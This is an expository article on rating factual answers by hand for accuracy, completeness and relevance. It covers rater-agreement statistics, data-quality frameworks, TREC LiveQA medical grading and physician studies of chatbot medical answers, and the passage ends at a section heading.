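# Rating Factual Answers by Hand: Accuracy, Completeness and Relevance as Separate Dimensions

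## What raters are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

In hand rating, people called raters read answers to factual questions and score them against written criteria, called a rubric. Many rubrics have a separate score for each aspect of quality, or dimension, instead of one overall mark. Three dimensions are common: accuracy (how far the answer's statements are true), completeness (how much of the information the question calls for is included) and relevance (how closely the answer keeps to the question). Information systems researchers were using similar lists to describe data in the 1990s, long before anyone applied them to chatbots.

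Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the papers from 2025, down from 51% in 2020, while 46% used language models as judges. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a model's judgments against people's, and such a check can't be more reliable than the human scores it uses.

### One question, four answers

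Suppose someone asks, "Why does pasta take longer to cook high in the mountains, and what can a cook do about it?" Here are four possible answers, with scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| | Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly. Boil it for longer or use a pressure cooker. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
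| Partial | Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly. | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 |
| False figure | Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature (about 60 °C at 3,000 metres) and the pasta cooks more slowly. Boil it for longer or use a pressure cooker. | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Off the question | Dried pasta usually consists of durum wheat semolina and water. It keeps for a year or more in a dry cupboard. | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

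Water at 3,000 metres boils at about 90 °C, not 60 °C. The partial answer and the answer with the false figure get the same average, though the first needs another sentence and the second needs a correction. Which is worse depends on the reader. A hungry climber is better off with the false figure, because the advice that follows it still works, but someone copying the temperature into a guidebook is better off with the partial answer. A rater giving one overall mark would probably give the off-topic answer less than 2.3, and nobody could tell from that mark that every word of the answer was true.

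Experts also disagree when they give overall verdicts. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to say which of two answers was better and why. They traced the specialists' frequent disagreements to differences in how much weight each person gave to different properties of an answer. Xu and colleagues concluded that evaluators should move away from the single overall score.

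When accuracy and completeness are scored separately, somebody has to decide which score each fault should lower, and by how much. One wrong number among several true statements might earn a 1, a 3 or a 4 for accuracy. If the answer had blamed thin air for lacking oxygen, it would have given a reason, but a false one, and a rater could defend either a high or a low score for completeness. The instructions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, define a complete answer partly as one that "accurately captures the main points", so a false explanation lowers both scores. The table above uses a simpler rule, in which false statements lower only the accuracy score.

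Completeness and relevance overlap too, since an answer that misses the question altogether fails on both. They differ when an answer is padded. With the two sentences about semolina added, the good answer is still complete but less relevant. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to questions about images, includes relevance because a system could otherwise raise its completeness score by putting in everything it had.

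### What a rater needs in order to judge

Yang and colleagues sort criteria for judging text by what the rater compares the text with: nothing beyond the text itself, the input, a target answer, or a standard outside all of these. The three dimensions fit this scheme fairly well. Raters judge relevance against the question, completeness against some idea of a full answer, and accuracy against facts about the world.

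A rater judging accuracy needs evidence, because a false figure such as "60 °C" reads as smoothly as the correct "90 °C". Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' written justifications with 50 from non-expert raters in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual correctness in 36 and the non-experts in 20. Expertise may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups judged different questions. Their methods also differed. The non-experts mostly checked whether documents supplied with the task supported a statement, and those documents covered only part of each answer.

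Support by a document is also different from truth. In *ragR* (2026), which describes software for building and testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, two raters were asked to judge from the retrieved text alone whether it supported each statement in a reference answer (an answer prepared in advance for comparison), regardless of whether the statement was true in general. This makes the task easier to do consistently, but a statement that repeats an error in the document still counts as supported.

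Completeness is harder to judge because raters must notice information that isn't there. One question in the study by Xu and colleagues was why people go bald on top of the head first. The expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both left out genetics. A rater who did not already know about the genetic cause would probably not have noticed the omission.

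A reference answer gives a non-expert the missing knowledge, but it usually records only one answer when there may be several good ones. If the reference for the pasta question mentions only the pressure cooker, a rater following it strictly will mark down a cook who says to boil the pasta for longer. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), a study of explanations assembled from several facts, shows how much good answers can be underrated: automatic scoring found at most half the completeness that manual scoring found.

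Judging relevance seldom takes specialist knowledge, but raters do have to interpret the question. The criteria in *Demo* (2025), a study of a question-answering system for long COVID, include the example of a question about the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear energy. The risk of a meltdown is relevant to that question, but the danger of a nuclear bomb is relevant only if the answer connects it to power generation. Relevance also depends on the rest of the answer. Raters in the 2021 study of explanations reported difficulty judging the relevance of a single fact in isolation. A remark about starch seems irrelevant in an answer about mountain cooking until the next sentence explains that starch softens more slowly in cooler water.

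*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form on which researchers can record such details, including whether the raters were experts and what practice they had before they started. These details affect how to interpret a score. An accuracy score of 5 for the pasta question is stronger evidence that the figures are right if the rater looked up boiling points than if the rater only thought the figures sounded right.

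### The forms a judgement can take

The simplest rating is yes or no, which suits small units, such as one statement checked against one document. McHugh, in a 2012 guide to rater agreement for health researchers, observes that reliability tends to be high when there are only two possible values and they are clearly distinct, and that it is harder to achieve with finer distinctions. A whole answer rarely fits clearly into one of two categories. If raters can only answer yes or no to "Is this answer complete?", they have to give the partial answer about pasta the same rating as the one about semolina.

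A scale allows scores between the extremes, but its points have to be defined. *ragR* defines both ends of its relevance scale. An answer scores 1 if it directly addresses the question and provides the requested information, and 0 if it is essentially unrelated or too vague or evasive. The completeness instructions in *LFQA-HP-1M*, written for a language model acting as judge, define completeness and give a range from 1 to 5. The judge has to identify what the question requires, compare the answer with that and choose a number. The instructions don't describe a 3, so two judges who both notice that the remedy is missing from the partial answer could reasonably choose 2 and 4.

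A rater choosing between two answers needs no scale. Xu and colleagues used this method, and their experts still reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question, including writing a justification. The choice ranks the two answers without showing how good either is, so a preference between two bad answers looks the same as one between two good ones. Most studies ask for an overall preference, but researchers could ask separately which answer is more accurate and which is more complete.

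A checklist splits the judgement into parts. *MAVIS* scores completeness this way, with a language model doing the scoring. The reference answer becomes a list of $m$ facts, the judge gives each fact $g_j$ a score $c(g_j, A)$ for how thoroughly answer $A$ covers it, and the scores are averaged:

$$\text{completeness}(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c(g_j, A)$$

To score relevance, the judge gives each sentence of the answer 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no relevance, and again averages the scores. A pasta checklist might have four items: lower pressure, lower boiling point, longer boiling and pressure cooker. With one point for each item present, the partial answer scores 2 out of 4, and anyone can see which two it lacks. The checklist doesn't cover the false figure, so accuracy still needs a separate check.

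### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how closely raters' scores for the same answers match. If two raters' scores differ widely, a reader has little reason to trust either set. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which both raters gave the same score.

Percent agreement is flawed because it includes agreement that happens by chance. Hallgren (2012) calculates how often this happens in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*. Two raters who each say yes to a random half of the cases will match on 50% of them. If each says yes to a random 10%, they will match on 82%, nearly all of them cases where both said no.

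The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement expected by chance away from the agreement observed, and divides by the most that could have remained:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 answers is accurate. They both say yes to 45 and both say no to 45. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater saying yes to five of them.

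| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater 1: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Each rater said yes half the time, so if they had judged at random at that rate, both would have said yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both no in another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. This means the raters achieved 40 of the 50 agreements possible beyond those expected by chance.

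Kappa's chance term is calculated as if the raters guessed independently on every item, at their usual rates of yes and no. McHugh doubts that this describes trained raters and advises researchers to calculate both percent agreement and kappa. That seems right, especially since kappa can fall very low when nearly all the answers belong in one category.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both score every answer. Larger projects rarely look like that, and they often use Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

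$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha works with any number of raters and with missing data. For the 100 answers above, alpha is 0.801, almost the same as kappa. A small example in the paper shows that raw agreement can be misleading. Two observers agree on six of ten items, but only one of those six is a yes, and alpha is 0.095.

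Alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can treat all mismatches alike or count a 1 against a 5 as far worse than a 1 against a 2. (Cohen's weighted kappa does something similar for two raters.) The choice of distance rule changes the result. One set of ratings in Krippendorff's paper yields an alpha of 0.743 when the values are treated as names, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. An alpha reported without its distance rule is therefore hard to compare with any other. Alpha also covers one variable at a time, so a study with three dimensions needs three alphas.

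Hallgren gives two conventions for judging whether agreement is high enough. Under the more generous one, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Under Krippendorff's, firm conclusions require values above 0.80, and tentative ones require at least 0.67. The worked example falls exactly on one of these cut-offs. Both sets of cut-offs are rules of thumb, and Krippendorff acknowledged that the acceptable level varies with the method and the question.

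For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or error. An ICC of 0.80 means that an estimated 80% of the variation comes from the answers.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, which can give very different numbers for the same data. Suppose a strict rater scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient one scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the answers the same way and their scores always differ by one point, so the ICC for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between raters. Consistency is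 enough for choosing the best of four answers, but a claim that answers average 4 out of 5 on accuracy also requires absolute agreement.

An ICC can also measure the reliability of either one rater's scores or the average of a whole panel's. Averages are steadier, so the panel figure is usually higher, and readers can learn little from it about how reliable a single rater would be.

None of these statistics can detect a mistake that the raters share. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among them, James (2026) distinguishes reliability, which is consistency between raters, from validity, which is whether they are measuring what they mean to measure. McHugh goes too far in reading percent agreement directly as the percentage of the data that is correct. Two raters who don't know the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres may agree perfectly, both giving a 5 for accuracy to the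 answer whose figure is wrong by 30 degrees.

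## Theory and surveys behind the three dimensions

In 1985 Donald Ballou and Harold Pazer, two researchers in business information systems, described data quality using four dimensions: accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. For example, a shop's list of customer addresses is accurate if each address is the customer's real one, and complete if no address is missing. It is consistent if the billing and delivery departments have the same address for each person, and timely if no address is out of date. Relevance isn't among the four, probably because a shop decides which columns it needs before anyone types in an address.

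Other researchers used the same words without agreeing on what they meant. Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, complained that accuracy had no commonly accepted definition, although researchers cited it more than any other dimension (25 times in the literature they drew on, against 16 for relevance and 15 for completeness). One author defined accuracy as correctness, while two others defined a correct record as one with accurate data, which made the definitions circular.

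Wand and Wang tried to derive the dimensions from the purpose of a database, which is to represent some part of the world. Every situation that can arise there needs at least one matching entry, and no entry may stand for two situations. A form with no room for a foreign address is incomplete because it can't record the addresses of some real customers. A single phone number box is ambiguous if it may hold either a home or an office number. An entry such as a birthday on 31 February is meaningless because it matches nothing that could exist. An entry is incorrect if it describes a possible situation but not the actual one.

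These definitions separate accuracy from completeness, but Wand and Wang noticed that missing information can lead to an error. A clerk who has no way to enter a foreign address may type in a false domestic one. Incomplete answers can have a similar effect. A cook who reads "use a pressure cooker", with no mention of a shorter cooking time, will probably overcook the pasta.

The scheme suits databases because a designer can list in advance the situations the entries must cover. Nobody has such a list for the question about pasta in the mountains, so the definition of completeness doesn't tell a rater which facts a full answer needs. Wand and Wang also deliberately left out relevance, assigning the questions of why people need data and what they do with it to a separate "external view" of the system.

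### Asking the people who use data

In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) defined data quality as fitness for use and ran a four-step project in which they asked people who worked with data what they cared about.

| Step | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 25 people in industry and 112 MBA students with work experience | Name attributes of data quality | 179 attributes |
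| Second survey | 355 MBA graduates | Rate the importance of 118 attributes | Twenty factors |
| First card sort | 18 people in industry | Sort twenty cards into three to five piles and label them | Fifteen dimensions kept, five dropped |
| Second card sort | 12 other people in industry | Put fifteen cards into four categories | 81% of placements as expected |

For the first list, Wang and Strong told people to go beyond four obvious attributes (timeliness, accuracy, availability and interpretability), then showed them 32 more to jog their memories, so the answers were partly prompted. For the second survey, they posted questionnaires to 1,500 graduates of one American university's MBA programme, and 24% of those who received one sent back a usable reply. The scale ran from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). "Accuracy" came first with a mean of 1.77 and "correct" second with 1.82.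 But respondents rated most attributes favourably, and 99 of the 118 had means of 5 or better.

Wang and Strong then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds items whose ratings rise and fall together. People who cared a lot about "readable" data also tended to care about "clear" and "easily understood" data, so those three attributes became one factor, ease of understanding. There were only about three respondents per attribute, fewer than statisticians recommend, so the factors might have been an accident of the sample. Wang and Strong reran the analysis with different numbers of factors, and fourteen of the twenty factors came out the same each time. The four weakest factors each consisted of a single attribute.

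Twenty dimensions are too many for most evaluations, so Wang and Strong had people sort them into groups, using cards that each gave a dimension's name and a short description. They already had four categories in mind, roughly accuracy, relevance, clear presentation and access, and had guessed which dimensions belonged in each. After the first sort, they changed some of those guesses and dropped five dimensions that people neither placed consistently nor rated as very important. One of these was cost-effectiveness, which seven people put with relevance, three put in other categories and eight put in a pile of its own.

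The fifteen surviving dimensions fall into four categories:

- Intrinsic: accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation.
- Contextual: relevance, completeness, timeliness, added value and an appropriate amount of data.
- Representational: ease of understanding, interpretability, conciseness and consistent presentation.
- Accessibility: ease of access and security.

The second sort, done by 12 people, is better evidence for this grouping than the first, done by 18. In the first sort, 70% of placements matched, but Wang and Strong had already adjusted the categories to fit the same 18 people's choices. The second group had not taken part in the first sort, though they had to choose among four categories that the researchers had already described.

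### Where completeness belongs

Wang and Strong first grouped completeness with accuracy. Twelve of the 18 participants in the first sorting exercise put it with relevance, and four put it with accuracy. The researchers moved it, reasoning that users judge completeness by their task.

That makes sense for answers too. The partial answer in the earlier example is complete for someone who asked only why pasta cooks slowly in the mountains, but partial for someone who also asked what a cook can do. The text is the same in both cases, so a rater has to decide what the reader wanted before scoring completeness. A rater can check the boiling point of water, though, without knowing anything about the reader.

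The vote was small. If 16 people chose at random between two piles, they would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly about 8% of the time. Wang had also taken the opposite position two years earlier, when Wand and Wang treated completeness, like correctness, as a property of data regardless of use. The two positions are compatible because they concern different things. A database designer can check whether a form has room for every kind of address, while a user wants to know whether the addresses needed for today's deliveries are there.

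In *A Framework for Information Quality Assessment*, Stvilia, Gasser and colleagues (2007) reviewed 32 earlier publications and arrived at 22 dimensions in three groups: intrinsic, relational (dependent on the context of use) and reputational. Accuracy and completeness appear in both the intrinsic and relational groups. Intrinsic accuracy means agreement with a stable reference such as a dictionary, and relational accuracy means correctly representing something else in the context of an activity or culture. Relational completeness means having as much information as the activity requires. Relevance appears only in the relational group, as the extent to which information is applicable in a given activity.

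Stvilia and colleagues also tried to measure some of these dimensions automatically. For Wikipedia articles, they calculated completeness from the article's length and its number of internal links, working and broken. The median completeness score was 5,014 for the articles that Wikipedia's editors had voted the best and 276 for random ones. Using this score and six other measures, a program found 92% of the best articles (recall), and 90% of its picks were right (precision). The measures together predicted the editors' choices well, but padding an article would raise its completeness score without making it more complete. In a separate study of catalogue records, the researchers often couldn't assess accuracy at all because they lacked knowledge of the subject.

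### What importance ratings can show

Wang and Strong's surveys are good evidence that people who use data want more than accuracy. This is a reason to include completeness and relevance on a rating form, since an evaluator who scores only accuracy will miss things that readers care about.

These survey answers are much weaker evidence about how people judge a particular text. The 355 respondents said how much accuracy mattered to them, but none of them rated the accuracy of an actual set of data. Interviews with people who train language models have the same limit when they record only what those people say they look for.

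A related problem is that the factor analysis separated dimensions whose *importance* varied independently from person to person. A rater may still find it hard to score them independently, because one glaring error can lower their opinion of everything else in the answer. Wang and Strong warned that attributes with nothing in common could end up in one factor because people found them equally important, but they expected a diverse sample to prevent this. Their questionnaire also gave no definitions, so two people who both gave "complete" a 2 may have had different things in mind.

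The means also don't supply weights for an overall score. Accuracy came first on average, but the means don't show how many missing facts are as bad as one false one, and that number is different for the hungry climber and the guidebook writer.

Later frameworks built on the survey anyway. Steuperaert, Poels and Devos (2024), in *A Reference Model for Information Quality in an IT Governance Context*, used it as the main foundation for an information model that became part of COBIT 5, a framework for governing organisations' computer systems. They found that the terms used elsewhere were still unsettled. DAMA, a professional association for data management, lists eight common dimensions, and one of them, integrity, includes ideas from accuracy, completeness and consistency, which are also on the list. Its Dutch chapter lists 44.

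### Two senses of information integrity

Integrity has a more definite meaning in auditing. The accounting scholar Efrim Boritz defined information integrity as representational faithfulness, meaning that the information corresponds to what it represents. In *Neo-Classical Principles for Information Integrity*, Christiaanse and Hulstijn adopt this definition and list accuracy, completeness, timeliness and validity (conformity with the applicable rules) as what it covers.

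Christiaanse and Hulstijn's case study shows how an auditor can check all of these. The Hartekampgroup, a Dutch organisation that cares for people with disabilities, paid a company to drive its clients to day centres. In 2002 its managers began to doubt the monthly invoices. Christiaanse and Hulstijn counted an invoice as faithful only if the records of trips ordered, driven and billed all matched and every trip complied with the contract. A trip billed at the wrong price would make the invoice inaccurate, and a trip missing from it would make it incomplete. A trip for a client without a transport permit would be invalid even if the driver had made it. The records often failed to match because clients fell ill or changed their plans and nobody wrote it down.

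Completeness is fairly easy to check here because the orders are a separate record of what the invoice should contain. A question comes with no such record, so evaluators have to write one, for example by preparing a reference answer or by listing in advance the facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain.

Flowerday and von Solms (2007), in *What constitutes information integrity?*, accept that perfect integrity is out of reach and borrow the auditing standard of reasonable assurance. Under this standard, auditors do enough work to be reasonably confident that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Raters could use the same test to decide whether a small error counts against accuracy. The false boiling point in the pasta answer, for example, is material to the guidebook writer but not to the climber.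 The drawback is that accuracy then depends on the reader as much as completeness does.

The accounting profession still uses the term this way, and Canada's professional body for accountants has issued guidance for organisations, *A framework for information integrity controls*, by Boritz and Datardina. Other definitions leave out completeness. *The Information Integrity Imperative* (Nayar, 2002), a white paper from a software company, defined integrity as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information, and called it a precondition for usefulness.

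Twenty-one years later a United Nations policy brief on digital platforms defined information integrity with the same three words. But the brief was about the information the public receives, and it named disinformation, misinformation and hate speech as the threats. In the same year Canada and the Netherlands launched an international declaration under which people should also encounter a variety of ideas. An auditor can test one invoice for integrity in Boritz's sense, whereas the policy sense applies to a whole society's supply of information, and no single answer could offer the variety described in the declaration. A high accuracy score for a chatbot's answers is therefore some evidence of both kinds of integrity, but not enough to establish either.

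### Relevance and the search for documents

Relevance came to answer rating mainly from research on finding documents. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, ran experiments to compare ways of indexing scientific papers. Cleverdon's team assembled a collection of 1,400 papers, a set of questions and judgements of which papers were relevant to which question. They could then score any search by two ratios:

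$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all papers found}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all relevant papers in the collection}}$$

Suppose a collection has twenty relevant papers, and a search returns ten papers, eight of them relevant. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. Returning the whole collection would raise recall to 1 but sharply lower precision.

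Relevance, the share of an answer that keeps to the question, resembles precision in document retrieval, and completeness, the share of the needed facts that the answer contains, resembles recall. Padding an answer with everything that might be useful is like returning the whole collection. Neither ratio measures truth. A paper with a mistaken measurement of wing drag is as relevant to a question about wing drag as a paper with the right one.

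The Cranfield judges also partly combined relevance and completeness. They graded papers on a five-point scale and gave the best grade to papers that were a complete answer to the question.

Information scientists argued for decades about what relevance was. Tefko Saracevic, who reviewed the debate in 1975 and often returned to it, treated relevance as a relation with several forms. Topical relevance connects a text with a subject, and situational relevance connects it with a person's task. A page on how altitude affects the boiling point of water is topically relevant to the pasta question, but it is of little use to a cook who has already read it or can't follow the physics. Wang and Strong's category was closer to situational relevance, since they described it to the card sorters as how far data are applicable to the user's task.

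Raters usually know nothing about the person who asked the question. They can still apply the narrower definition of relevance, which requires only that an answer keep to the question. Under that definition, though, an answer can earn full marks for relevance without helping the person who asked.

### From records to answers

From the late 1960s, well before researchers rated chatbots, investigators in the United States tested librarians' answers to factual questions. They had people visit or telephone library reference desks with questions whose answers the investigators already knew. They called the method unobtrusive testing because the librarians believed they were helping an ordinary member of the public. In 1986, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure summed up the results as the "55 percent rule", meaning that reference staff answered only a little over half of such questions correctly.

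The method's strengths are that every library gets the same questions, the scorers have the right answers, and the librarians don't know they are being tested. But it works best with short questions that have one settled answer, for which accuracy and completeness are nearly the same. If someone asks for the year a bridge opened, a correct answer is also a complete one. Joan Durrance objected in 1989 that accuracy was only part of the service, and instead asked people whether they would go back to the same librarian. Their answers reflect the librarian's courtesy and effort as well as the information given, and people who don't know the right answer may return to a librarian who gave them a wrong one.

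Answers on community question-and-answer sites such as Yahoo! Answers were longer and written by strangers, and researchers rated them on more dimensions. In 2010 Chirag Shah and Jeffrey Pomerantz asked paid online workers to rate answers from the site on 13 criteria, including completeness and relevance, with five workers per answer. They compared the ratings with the askers' choices of the best answer and found that the criteria matched those choices well. A year earlier Soojung Kim and Sanghee Oh had studied the comments that askers left when they chose a best answer. The largest group of reasons was social and emotional, such as agreement or thanks for support. An asker's choice is therefore good evidence of satisfaction but weaker evidence of accuracy, because askers often don't know enough about the subject to judge whether an answer is accurate.

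### The LiveQA medical scale

LiveQA was a contest for question-answering systems at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The main contest used questions from Yahoo! Answers. In 2017 the organisers added a medical task, described in *Overview of the Medical Question Answering Task at TREC 2017 LiveQA* by Ben Abacha, Agichtein and colleagues. It had 104 questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. These were often misspelt and often combined several questions in one.

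For each question, the organisers collected one or more reference answers from trusted sources. NIST assessors read the question and the reference answers, wrote down in their own words what the person was asking, and used all of this to grade the systems' answers. The four grades were correct and complete (4), correct but incomplete (3), incorrect but related (2) and incorrect (1). For the rankings, the organisers converted these grades to scores from 0 to 3 and averaged them.

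The best of the eight entries averaged 0.637. It answered about 26% of the questions correctly, and about 10% both correctly and completely. Those percentages are more informative than the average, because a system could average 1.0 either by answering a third of the questions correctly and completely and scoring zero on the rest, or by giving an incorrect but related answer to every question.

A single grade is quick to give and makes answers easy to rank. It also sensibly places a correct answer above an incorrect one, however complete the incorrect one is. But it assumes that answers lose completeness first, then correctness, then any connection with the question, and the pasta answers don't follow that order.

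| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance | Grade on the LiveQA scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Good, padded with facts about semolina | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Partial | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| False figure | 3 | 5 | 5 | None fits: 2 or 3 |
| Off the question | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

The answer with the false boiling point includes everything the question calls for, but one number is wrong. A 3 would mean that it is correct but incomplete, when it is complete but contains an error. A 2 would mean that it is incorrect, although its explanation and advice are both right. An assessor has to pick one, and someone reading the grade later can't tell what the fault was. The same is true of the off-topic answer, which gets one of the two "incorrect" grades even though it contains nothing false. Padding doesn't affect the grade.

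Real grades from the contest show the same confusion. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019) reprints the answers to question 36, about what causes congenital diaphragmatic hernia (a hole in the muscle under the lungs that is present from birth), whether marriage between cousins can cause it, and what lung disease the baby might have for life. One system returned a description of the condition that named two lung problems behind the babies' breathing failure. It got a 1, the same grade as a passage about facial palsy, a different condition. A message from the founder of a support charity got a 2, though it explained nothing about causes or lungs.

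Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman tested their own systems on the same questions with the same scale. For question 36, their main system found three answers that earned a 4. One of them explained that the hernia is rarely inherited but didn't mention lungs. The contest's organisers had said a complete answer should cover every part of a question, so by that rule this answer deserved a 3. The contest had used different assessors, which may explain some of the leniency.

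A doctor, a medical librarian and a researcher in medical informatics graded the answers in this later test. The doctor's grades matched each of the other two assessors' exactly for about 79% of answers on average, and for about 89% when the researchers merged the four grades into correct and incorrect. Roughly half of the mismatches were therefore between grades on the same side of that line, such as complete and incomplete. The researchers reported the agreement as F1 scores of 88% and 94%. F1 combines precision with recall, and their method fixed recall at 100%, which made the F1 scores higher than the plain percentages of matches. None of these figures corrects for chance agreement. Because each answer received only one grade, they also can't show whether two assessors who chose 3 and 4 disagreed about the medicine or about how much information the question required.

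## Expert panels that scored medical answers on rating scales

After LiveQA, researchers who tested chatbots on medical questions mostly replaced its single grade with separate scores. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) reused LiveQA questions but had clinicians judge separately whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, left something out, might cause harm or showed bias. In more than a hundred smaller studies from hospitals and medical schools, a few doctors typically chose questions, typed them into a chatbot and scored its answers.

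### Two scales from Vanderbilt

*Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023) used an early design that others copied. It tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but researchers were still using versions of its rating scales in 2026.

Thirty-three physicians from 17 specialties at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 180 questions. About half had a yes-or-no answer, and the rest called for a description or a list. Goodman and colleagues wanted questions with clear, uncontroversial answers in medical guidelines that had not changed since the start of 2021, because the chatbot had little information about later events. One investigator asked the chatbot each question in a new conversation. Each physician then scored the answers to their own questions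 on two scales.

| Score | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely incorrect | Incomplete: significant parts are missing |
| 2 | More incorrect than correct | Adequate: covers every aspect with the minimum information required |
| 3 | About equally correct and incorrect | Comprehensive: covers every aspect and adds more than the rater expected |
| 4 | More correct than incorrect | |
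| 5 | Nearly all correct | |
| 6 | Completely correct | |

Two senior members of the team wrote another 104 questions, on melanoma, immunotherapy and ten common conditions, and scored the answers. Across all 284 answers, the median score was 5.5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness.

Those medians make the chatbot look more dependable than it was. In the set of 180 answers, the median accuracy score was 5, but 15 answers were completely incorrect. The median would have been the same if each of those 15 had scored 4. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that the chatbot was sometimes "spectacularly and surprisingly wrong".

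One physician asked which oral antibiotics can treat MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. The chatbot listed seven drugs and recommended laboratory tests and a specialist's advice. Two of the seven, daptomycin and telavancin, come only as injections. The list also left out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which the physician considered one of the most important oral options. The answer scored 3 for accuracy and 1 for completeness.

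The two scores correspond to different corrections, deleting two drugs and adding one. An answer that correctly named only doxycycline could have scored 6 for accuracy but only 1 for completeness. The accuracy score doesn't quite match its label, though. Five of the seven drugs do come in oral form, which sounds more like "more correct than incorrect" (a 4) than an even split. Perhaps the physician thought the two errors were serious, or perhaps the missing drug lowered the accuracy score as well. The completeness scale is too coarse to help, since an answer missing one important drug gets the same 1 as an answer missing six.

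The completeness scale can also reward padding. An answer has to go beyond what the rater expected to earn a 3, so the good answer about cooking pasta in the mountains, which covers exactly what the question calls for, would get a 2. Adding some facts about semolina might raise it to a 3, and Goodman and colleagues had no relevance scale on which a rater could mark the answer down for including them. Of the 165 answers that received a completeness score, 96 got a 3, and some of those may have done so because they were long.

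### One rater, and some missing scores

In the main set, only the physician who wrote a question scored the answer to it. One advantage is that the scorer knew what the question meant. But if answers about cancer score lower than those about neurology, a reader can't tell whether the chatbot's answers about cancer were worse or the cancer specialist was stricter. The physicians also had no written reference answers and relied on their own expertise.

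Goodman and colleagues had two physicians score each of the 104 extra answers. The physicians' weighted kappas were 0.6 to 0.7 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness. When the same two physicians later scored GPT-4's answers to the 44 questions on melanoma and immunotherapy, kappa fell to 0.4 for accuracy and 0.01 for completeness. Completeness averaged 2.8 out of 3 in that round, and scores bunched near the top of the scale can by themselves make kappa very low, so the 0.01 doesn't show that the physicians had become careless.

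The physicians gave no completeness score to answers that were completely incorrect. This makes sense for a question with a one-word answer, such as the stage of a melanoma 1.2 mm deep that had not spread. The chatbot answered IA instead of IB, which left nothing to score for completeness. But a longer answer can address every part of a question and get every part wrong, and leaving it unscored hides the fact that it covered everything. Counting the 15 unscored answers as incomplete would lower the average completeness score only from 2.4 to 2.3. It would probably have a larger effect on the correlation between accuracy and completeness scores, which was 0.4 (0 means no relation, and 1 means that both scores rank the answers identically). A correlation this modest doesn't by itself show that the physicians judged the two dimensions separately.

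The team also repeated the 34 questions whose first answers had scored 1 or 2 for accuracy, 8 to 17 days after first asking them. The median accuracy score rose from 2 to 4, and Goodman and colleagues suggested that updates to the model might be the reason. One question was how long a certain kind of stroke patient should take two anti-clotting drugs. The first answer, at least a year, scored 1. Eleven days later, the chatbot's answer of 90 days scored 6.

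Scores would be likely to improve like this even if the model hadn't changed. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so repeating only the questions it answered worst will usually produce better answers. The team would also have needed to repeat some of the questions that had scored 6, to see how many answers got worse. *The utility of generative artificial intelligence Chatbot (ChatGPT)* (2025), a study of teaching material for trainee anaesthetists, has the same weakness because its raters rescored only ten of the lowest-scoring answers.

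### How later studies changed the scales

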